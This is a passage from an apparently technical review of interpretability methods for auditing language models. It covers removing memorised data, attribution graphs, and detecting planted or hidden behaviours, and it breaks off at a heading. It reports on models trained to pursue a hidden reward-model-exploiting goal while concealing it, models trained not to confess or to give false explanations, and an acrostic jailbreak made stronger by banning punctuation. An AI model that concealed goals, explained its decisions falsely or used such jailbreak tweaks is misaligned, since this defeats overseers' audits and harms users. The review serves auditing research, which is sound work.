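Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

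One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This also makes the result matter for audits, because an edit only has to make the new answer more likely than the old one, and it can do that from a layer that had little to do with the old answer. The researchers also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer despite the noise used in tracing. Tracing predicted success to some extent in the last of these, which most resembles tracing, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

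Later work has mostly accepted this. Chang and colleagues zeroed neurons instead of retraining them because retraining can succeed even when the location is wrong, whereas zeroing allows much less freedom to change the output. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that extended the finding from editing to unlearning. An auditor therefore cannot use a successful edit as proof that the developer found the stored information. Finding it may still make removal last longer, and the main evidence for this so far is the email results in *LACUNA*.

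### Suppressing recitation without locating passages

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reduced recitation without using memorised text to choose which attention heads to remove. They learned an on-or-off gate for each head, penalising every active head and any rise in perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2 XL, the gates switched off 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of sequences the model recited from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on other WikiText articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

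They repeated this with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Switching off 558 heads reduced the count to 1,133. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads, since switching off different sets reduced it. However, the smaller set was less effective, and the two sets overlap. Their sizes add up to 1,287, but the model has only 1,200 heads, so they share at least 87. The results would look much the same if those shared heads mattered most.

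In GPT-2 XL, switching off 729 random heads left only 330 recited sequences, fewer than switching off the chosen heads did, but raised perplexity to 146.82. Choosing the heads carefully therefore preserved the model's language ability but did not make the removal more effective. The two Pythia models give somewhat better evidence of selectivity. In the smaller one, switching off the chosen heads left 2,875 sequences and switching off random heads left 4,326, although the two counts were nearly equal with 50-token prompts.

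At least one row of the GPT-2 XL control results is probably wrong. The tables for WikiText and LAMBADA give identical counts for random removal (140, 330 and 910 for prompts of 16, 32 and 50 tokens), although one control removed 729 heads and the other 558. Each count is an average over five random sets, so three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads for their effect on WikiText and then tested the model on more WikiText, so the better perplexity may only mean that they had specialised it for Wikipedia. They did not test reasoning, factual recall or long documents, and the model may have got worse at these.

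A small loss of accuracy on each token could explain the fall in exact recitation, as with the single head that Eichin and colleagues zeroed in Pythia 1B. With 50-token prompts, the pruned GPT-2 XL recited 1,103 of 4,800 sequences (23%), even though each had to match for 50 tokens instead of 32. Much of the text evidently remained in the model and could be elicited with a longer prompt.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removes directions in the weights instead of whole heads. Curvature measures how sharply a model's loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that many texts rely on has high curvature on average. One that only a few memorised passages use may have high curvature for those passages, but its average over a large sample is low. Removing the low-curvature directions should therefore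 disrupt recitation more than general ability.

To find them, they rewrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

The vectors vⱼ are the main directions of the activations entering the matrix, and μⱼ is the strength of each. The vectors uᵢ and strengths λᵢ describe the gradients at its output in the same way. If the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. An edit that keeps 60% of the total would keep only the first component.

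Merullo and colleagues made this edit in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages from the training data, and to 16.1% on a set of famous quotations that they had not used to tune the edit. Another method, which trained a mask on known memorised passages, reduced recitation to 6.0% on similar passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the edit and slightly more with the mask.

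The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on recalling facts without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it followed exactly the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives. These abilities seem to rely on the same narrowly used directions as recitation, so a developer could not remove recitation without harming them.

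A simpler edit, which removed the weakest directions of the matrices in layer 21 and ignored curvature, worked about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model (3.0% and 17.5%). As with the pruned heads, a successful edit in one place does not show that the text was stored only there. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the text. When they shifted the starting point of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and they expect further training to bring some of the text back.

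### Giving memorised text its own neurons

If ordinary training mixes memorised text with general ability, a developer could try to keep them apart from the start. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tested how much the two mix. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Localization methods could remove the random strings with little harm to the model, but they struggled to remove the natural stories and did more damage. A test on random strings can therefore overstate how well a method works on real documents.

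Simply confining the repeated stories to their own neurons did not work. The model learned less from them, and removing those neurons hurt its general performance more as training went on, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. This is a reason for caution about *LACUNA*, which also restricts the weights that its planted data can change. Boglioni and colleagues know which weights the data was written to, but other weights may also help the model reproduce it.

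Ghosal and colleagues instead train a shared 70% of the MLP neurons on every text. The remaining neurons are "sinks". Each document has an identifier that switches on the same subset of sinks whenever the document appears. General patterns occur in many documents, so they build up in the shared neurons. Details of a single document build up in its sinks because fewer other documents overwrite them there. The developer removes all the sinks after training.

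In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, with little or no drop in general performance. A good deal of memorisation therefore remains in the shared neurons. The method also depends on recognising repeated documents. It still worked when the identifiers were wrong 10% of the time, but much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues did not test it against deliberate attempts at extraction. An auditor cannot use it on a model that was trained in the ordinary way.

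### Images that return after pruning

Image generators provide the clearest evidence that a model can retain data it no longer reproduces. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt. Researchers thought they had located the weights that make such models copy training images. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports individual neurons responsible for memorisation, and *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports a compact set of weights, found with a pruning method called Wanda. After pruning, the original captions mostly stopped producing the copied images.

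*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) showed that most of the images were still in the pruned models. All five people who wrote *Finding NeMo* also worked on this paper. For each pruned model, the researchers adjusted the text embedding for 50 steps to find one that reproduced the image. The table gives the percentage of memorised images that two versions of Stable Diffusion could still reproduce.

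| Pruning method | v1.4, original captions | v1.4, adjusted embeddings | v2.0, original captions | v2.0, adjusted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20 | 99 | 6 | 100 |
| Wanda | 0 | 72 | 0 | 53 |

To check whether the adjustment itself had put the image into the embedding, Kowalczuk and colleagues tried it on images that the model had not memorised. Fifty steps reproduced at most 2% of them, and forcing the model to produce an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps.

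They also argue that memorisation has no fixed location. For one image, they found 100 widely scattered embeddings that all produced it. The weights that Wanda selected for these embeddings overlapped by less than 60% in most layers, which is similar to the overlap for captions of different images. Their comparison between NeMo and Wanda is weaker evidence, because NeMo searches attention layers and Wanda searches feed-forward layers, so they could not have selected the same weights. Training all of the model's weights to resist such embeddings worked much better than pruning, leaving 2% of images recoverable in v1.4 and 6% in v2.0.

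Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*. They ran the same models with and without the prompt and looked for the heads whose attention changed most. For memorised images, a few heads in the first four of the 16 text-reading layers stood out. Weakening the top three heads in each layer reduced copying far more than weakening the bottom three, which had almost no effect. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has eight heads in each of these layers, so three random heads would usually include at least one of the top three.

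Their final method removes only the part of each head's output that depends on the prompt. Applying it to the early heads in v1.4 lowered the average similarity to the training image from 0.51 to 0.16, and the score for how well images match their prompts from 0.30 to 0.26. When it was applied to the other twelve layers instead, similarity fell to 0.22 and the prompt-matching score to 0.19. The early heads are therefore the more efficient target, but changing the other layers also reduces similarity to the training image.

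The two papers' findings are compatible. The heads that Lian and colleagues found control how strongly a caption steers the image, so weakening them can stop the caption from producing a copy. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that the memorised image can remain in the model even when its caption is blocked. Because Lian and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and mainly test the original captions, they have shown that a few heads matter for triggering a memorised image, but not that the image "lives" there.

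### What an auditor may infer when the text disappears

If a developer removes the parts that a localization method picked out and the auditor's prompts no longer produce the memorised text, this shows only that the text is suppressed for those prompts. To claim that the removed parts were special, the auditor also needs a control that damages the model about as much, because random pruning stopped GPT-2 XL from reciting too. Removing the same number of random components is not an adequate control if it raises perplexity fifteenfold. The auditor should also test related passages, since the model may use the removed parts for a whole category of text.

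Erasure would mean that no prompt or modest amount of further training could recover the text from the model. No experiment can prove this completely, but an auditor can try to disprove it. The auditor can easily test longer and shifted prompts and measure the probability of near-copies under random sampling. With white-box access, the auditor can also train the model briefly on unrelated personal data or search for embeddings that recover the text.

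These attacks need a baseline from a model that never saw the text. Someone's email address often follows from their name, so a few correct answers in 200 attempts may be guesses. A long enough search can also make a model produce almost anything. If the attacks extract the text no more easily from the edited model than from the baseline, the auditor can report that they found no trace of it.

The difference between suppressing memorised data and removing it matters more when people outside the company have the weights. A company that serves a model only through its own website can prevent users from retraining it or supplying their own embeddings, so suppression may be adequate if it works across varied prompts. Once the weights are public, anyone can run these stronger attacks, or switch the pruned heads back on if the developer disabled them only at runtime.

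## Using internal evidence to find hidden behaviours and failure modes

An auditor looking for memorised text can compare a model's output with its training data, but for most other failures there is nothing comparable to check against. Testers who want to explain a failure they have already seen can start from its transcript. Finding a failure that nobody has seen is harder with circuit methods, because they need a prompt that elicits the behaviour.

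### Tracing one response

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. These graphs trace how a model produces one token in response to one prompt. The method doesn't require a corrupted prompt, so it suits an auditor who has a single bad transcript and no obvious matched prompt to compare it with.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is a dictionary of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a more readable but less accurate model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement with the largest dictionary produced the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This test left out the tokens the original predicted most confidently.

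To trace a particular prompt, they add the dictionary's errors back in and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and each active feature affects later features in proportion to its strength:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, w is the weight of its connection to feature t on this prompt, and h_t is the total input to t. Feature t becomes active if h_t passes a threshold. The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

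Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth. This often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand and label the groups. The graph describes the substitute model, so they then test it on the original by strengthening or suppressing the features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

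### Why a model invented an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and correctly declined to answer. But when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write.

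The graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the model something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and "known answer" features suppress it. These invented figures show how the inputs could add up if a "can't answer" feature had a threshold of 1.0:

| Input to "can't answer" (invented figures) | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan | Andrej Karpathy |
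|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Unfamiliar name | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known answer (activation × weight) | 0 | 5.0 × −0.5 = −2.5 | 2.8 × −0.5 = −1.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

On this account, Karpathy's name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model cannot reliably name one of his papers. Interventions support this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough on the Karpathy question, the model declined to answer. When they activated the same features on the Batkin question, it named a seemingly random sport.

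However, the researchers had to change the features by much more than their natural activations, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Developers also couldn't use the explanation to pick out a part to simply remove, because suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes replaced "Basketball" with words such as "Hypothetical".

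Another trace helped researchers strengthen a known attack. A user had hidden the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a phrase and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. The graph showed that features for a new sentence promoted the refusal, so the researchers tried telling the model to use no punctuation, which made the attack somewhat more effective.

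The same case exposes two gaps in the method. The graph could not show why the model failed to refuse as soon as it had written "bomb", because the graph traces active features and the missing refusal features were mostly inactive. The graph also treats attention patterns as given. When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features, the model mostly refused directly if attention was frozen, but continued to comply if attention could change.

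Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement rather than a score on a fixed test, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor should therefore expect most attempts to fail, and cannot treat a failed attempt as evidence that nothing is wrong.

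In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making these graphs on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, which also processes images, but human experts still have to turn each graph into a circuit. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) instead uses the shape of the graph to predict whether a reasoning step is faulty. This could help flag faulty steps without anyone having to read the graphs, although it does not identify the circuit behind the error.

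### A hidden goal that the researchers knew about

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores their answers. The model they studied had learned from fictional documents that reward models have odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. It tried to give answers that fit those biases, and was penalised in training for mentioning them.

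One feature that represented these preferences was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried. When they removed the conversation format but kept the same text, it was active in only one. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability that the model added an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, 98% of sampled continuations told the user to vote or to call the emergency services. Suppressing the features reduced this to 6%.

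The features mattered less for the model's preference for chocolate, which came mostly through other pathways, probably because training had rewarded that habit directly. An auditor who monitored only the hidden-goal features could therefore miss some of the behaviour the goal had produced.

This was not a test of detection, because the researchers knew the goal and could look for features that matched it. They had also trained their dictionary on data that included the documents describing the preferences. An outside auditor would have to search millions of features without knowing which concept to look for.

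### Searching for planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested detection by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it.

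They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only answers that kept the secret. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) also penalised example confessions. Training one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods produced 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because a real audit that reported one true problem and nine false ones would not be much use.

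The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and used a second model to write many varied openings. Two other black-box tools that also had a second model's help reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model, none of the three did better than chat.

AuditBench included five white-box tools. Two used steering vectors, and a third listed active sparse-autoencoder features. The fourth, the logit lens, converted activations in a middle layer directly into token predictions. The fifth used activation oracles, which are models trained to interpret activations, to describe those activations in words. None of these tools traces a circuit, so AuditBench tests the value of internal access in general.

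| Planted through | Trained not to confess with | Average white-box tool, compared with chat alone | Raw-text tool with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations | SFT | Within 1 point | Modest gain |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better |

The white-box tools therefore helped on only one of the four groups, and the raw-text tool did much better on that group. Part of the raw-text tool's advantage probably comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own habits may reproduce that material when it continues a document, but a developer's real mistake wouldn't usually come with such documents. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the best black-box tools had a second model to write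 their prompts.

The white-box tools helped in some cases. With a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using sparse-autoencoder features. The features pointed it towards AI governance, and it then questioned the model about that. But it succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles, and in 15 using either of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers.

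Sometimes a tool revealed a useful clue and the agent did not follow it up. One model wrote code that passed tests only because it contained the expected answers. The feature list included input and output formats for programming contests, but the agent asked only general questions about coding. An attribution graph would give such an agent more evidence but also much more to interpret. Tools could also mislead, as when steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have and reduced overall success to 22.3%.

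### When the model's own explanation is wrong

If a model reveals its hidden rule when asked, a white-box tool may appear useful only because the black-box comparison did not include asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule. Each input had ten fields, and the rule was a decision tree using one to four of them. In one scenario, a model might break a safety policy only when logging is off and oversight is low.

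A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, such as how much the system trusts the user, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. An agent saw ten inputs with a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict that model's decisions on 90 more. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent.

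| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

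When the model explained its decision truthfully, asking it was the best method. When its explanation was missing or false, gradient methods did better than the ten examples alone by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points. RelP, the most successful white-box method, here scored the ten input fields rather than the model's components, so it showed what the decision depended on without locating anything inside the model.

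The circuit-tracing tool built attribution graphs from ready-made transcoders. It did no better than the examples alone in two conditions and gained half a point in the third, well within the margin of error. Zhong and colleagues accept that the graphs may need better presentation before an agent can use them.

They also measured what some of the other tools' scores reflected. For RelP, 56% of the variation depended on whether a field was part of the rule, compared with at most 2.3% for the sparse-autoencoder features and the logit lens. Much of the variation in some of these scores depended simply on which field was being scored. A tool can therefore accurately detect that the model represents the oversight level without showing whether the model uses it. This comparison did not include circuit tracing.

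The last row of the table suggests that the gain from gradients is real but easy to match. A simple program that had no access to the model's internals, but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, did almost as well as RelP when explanations were false. Gradients helped most when examples were scarce, so an auditor who can query the model freely would have less to gain from them. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over using the examples alone grew to about ten points when explanations were missing or false.

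### Failures that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on a narrow subject leaves unusual traces in a model's activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that arose naturally. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator flag unexpected responses. The investigator then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find what caused the behaviour.

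In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function that returns a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The original names had caused the mistake. This black-box process found and explained the failure, and a complete investigation cost about one or two dollars.

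The researchers then tested whether internal tools could help an AI predictor judge which edits would change a model's behaviour. The predictor could read the conversation and use sparse-autoencoder features, an activation oracle, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the three improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies.

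The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions reported this link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding these links may require access to weights or circuits, which none of the tools provided. Attribution graphs represent causal links, so they are a natural candidate for the same test, though their poor results in *Pando* are a reason to expect only modest success.

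They also re-examined four published cases in which the description-writing tool had helped explain strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Researchers who present a circuit as an explanation could run the same check to see whether the circuit showed them anything they would not have guessed without it.

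The experiment favours black-box methods because it includes only failures whose causes can be found by editing the prompt. It cannot show how well internal tools would perform when editing the prompt cannot reveal the cause, for example when a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test but did not say so.

### Bias that swapping words did not reveal

There is a clearer case for internal access in the steering-vector audits by Cyberey and colleagues, which exposed bias that word swaps had missed. For each input, they took the activation h at one layer, removed whatever it already contained along the gender direction, and added a chosen amount back:

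$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v$$

Here v is the steering vector, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and ρ is how far the original activation lies from a neutral point along v̂. Varying λ from −1 to 1 moves the representation from one end of the gender scale to the other. The sensitivity score is the slope of the model's decision against λ.

In Llama 3.1 8B, stating that a loan applicant was male instead of female raised the predicted chance of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points. Steering gave a score of 5.1 in the same direction. The two numbers are on different scales, but a further test supported the steering result. When the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the gap between men and women was 4.3 points. The gap fell to 1.3 points when they also included names that are at least 90% male or female.

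Steering barely changed how much the model relied on other facts, such as the applicant's credit history. Adding names disturbed these more.

The results on race are harder to interpret. In a simulated trial with Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, steering towards the representation of a black defendant gave a conviction score of 19.7 with one vector but only 4.6 with another built from different data. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for black defendants. Steering and stating the race also had opposite effects in the other three models. Both results could be real if the models respond differently to an explicit mention of race, but the researchers did not check this with a test like the one with names.

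Steering changes activations along a direction in the residual stream, which every later attention head and MLP layer can read. A high score shows that the decision depends on that direction, but not which components use it, so the method can detect bias without locating it. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model treats men and women differently.

### Internal evidence in real pre-release audits

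AI companies already use some internal evidence when they assess new models. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic did so in the system cards, or reports, that it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic used interpretability tools for questions that had no known answer to check against, such as whether a model was reasoning about its grader without saying so. Most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

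Karvonen and colleagues do not say that any of this evidence came from circuits. The studies of attribution graphs, planted behaviours and natural failures also report no case in which a circuit changed a decision to release a model. The best-documented use of circuits is still to explain particular responses that someone has already chosen to study.

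## Why localization misses distributed and context-dependent behaviour

Most circuit searches score parts of the model one at a time, on one set of prompts and for one output token, then keep only the parts with the highest scores. Each of these choices can make the search miss part of a behaviour. If an auditor finds no circuit for a bias, or only a small one, the model may still have the bias in a form the search detects poorly.

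### Redundant components

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, carry the same gender information to the output, and one of them is enough for the full effect:

$$\text{bias score} = 0.5 \times \min(a + b,\ 1)$$

Here a and b are 1 when the head is working and 0 when the auditor has ablated it.

| Heads ablated (invented figures) | a + b | Bias score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.50 | – |
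| A only | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

An auditor who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. EAP would miss both heads too, because a small change to either one doesn't change the score while both are working. The whole effect is in the interaction, which is the damage from removing both heads minus the damage from removing each alone.

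GPT-2 Small's three name movers and eight backup heads come close to this on the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the name movers alone lowers the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In an audit, joint damage that exceeds the sum of the separate effects is a clear sign of redundancy.

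Their remedy is to ablate a set of heads S that the auditor already suspects, then measure how much more each remaining head u matters:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S \; - \; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ in the intact model}$$

In the toy case, with head A as S, head B has a growth of 0.50 and an irrelevant head has zero. In GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

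The method depends on starting with the right heads. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The score is also less informative outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, its average rank agreement with the repair they measured directly was 0.12.

A simpler check is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that represent animacy, the difference between living and non-living things. In four models, a second EAP-IG search found no replacement circuit with meaningful faithfulness, so compact backups are not universal, although Chen and colleagues found a second IOI circuit in GPT-2. The check can still miss a backup, because EAP-IG scores edges separately and the first circuit may have contained edges that any replacement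 would also need.

### Self-repair after an ablation

Even without an exact duplicate, later layers can partly make up for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

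Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is ablated. They compared the head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token, with the actual change in that logit after ablation. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction. An auditor therefore cannot correct for it by multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor.

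Some of the repair involves no backup component. Before producing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards, the change in the correct token's logit from this step and the missing head is

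$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the logit is 5 and the ratio is 1.02, both invented numbers, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.10 − 0.51 = −0.41. Rescaling has repaired 0.09, or 30% of the 0.3 in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair in real models.

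Self-repair can also come from components that normally suppress a behaviour. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two heads that normally counteract the name movers. These heads have less to suppress when the name movers are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, they varied the signal in one or two important neurons, which they call the core, instead of deleting it. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons their values for the opposite answer. They then fitted a line to the contribution of each later component r:

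$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had reliable slopes, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A straight line suggests that a component responds steadily all the time, since a backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a bend. The lines predicted two intermediate doses fairly well, although this does not exclude a gentle curve. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights link them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes may differ among other components.

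If they are right, an auditor could find many potential backups in the intact model, but some would have negative scores. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered support for the correct verdict by 2.1 in normal use and raised it by 3.9 when the core's signal was reversed. An auditor who kept only the components that promote a bias would discard a neuron like this, then find that it helped restore the bias after the others were disabled. A direct effect much larger than the ablation effect is a sign of such repair.

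### Superposition and components with several roles

Localization assumes that an auditor can tell what a component does. Zhang and colleagues explain that this often fails because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction across many neurons. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere little with one another, but a single neuron contributes to several features.

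Consider a layer with two neurons and three features. In terms of the two neurons, a gender stereotype has the direction (0.87, 0.50), medical vocabulary has (−0.87, 0.50), and plural nouns have (0, −1). Setting a neuron to zero weakens each feature along its own direction as follows:

| Neuron set to zero (invented figures) | Stereotype | Medical vocabulary | Plural nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −75% | −75% | 0 |
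| Second | −25% | −25% | −100% |

The auditor cannot weaken the stereotype without weakening medical vocabulary just as much. The problem is usually worse for whole attention heads and MLP layers, because they combine many more features.

This may explain why the circuits of heads and MLP layers that Li and Subramani found were mostly not specific to one task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. When they ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's, for most tasks this harmed the other tasks about as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception. Ablating its components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

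Circuits made of smaller units are more specific to their task. With single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 0.7 points for heads and MLP layers. But the neurons that matter change from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of them. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt when the units were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

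An auditor must therefore choose between a stable circuit that serves many tasks and a specific one that covers little of what happens on any given prompt. Sparse-autoencoder features did not resolve this trade-off in a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Li and Subramani suggest another possible reason for the overlap, that models learn general-purpose operations and reuse them. In that case the search has correctly found parts that every task needs, but an auditor still could not remove them safely. The auditor would see the same warning sign, that ablating the supposed bias circuit also damages arithmetic or factual recall.

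### Circuits that change with the prompt

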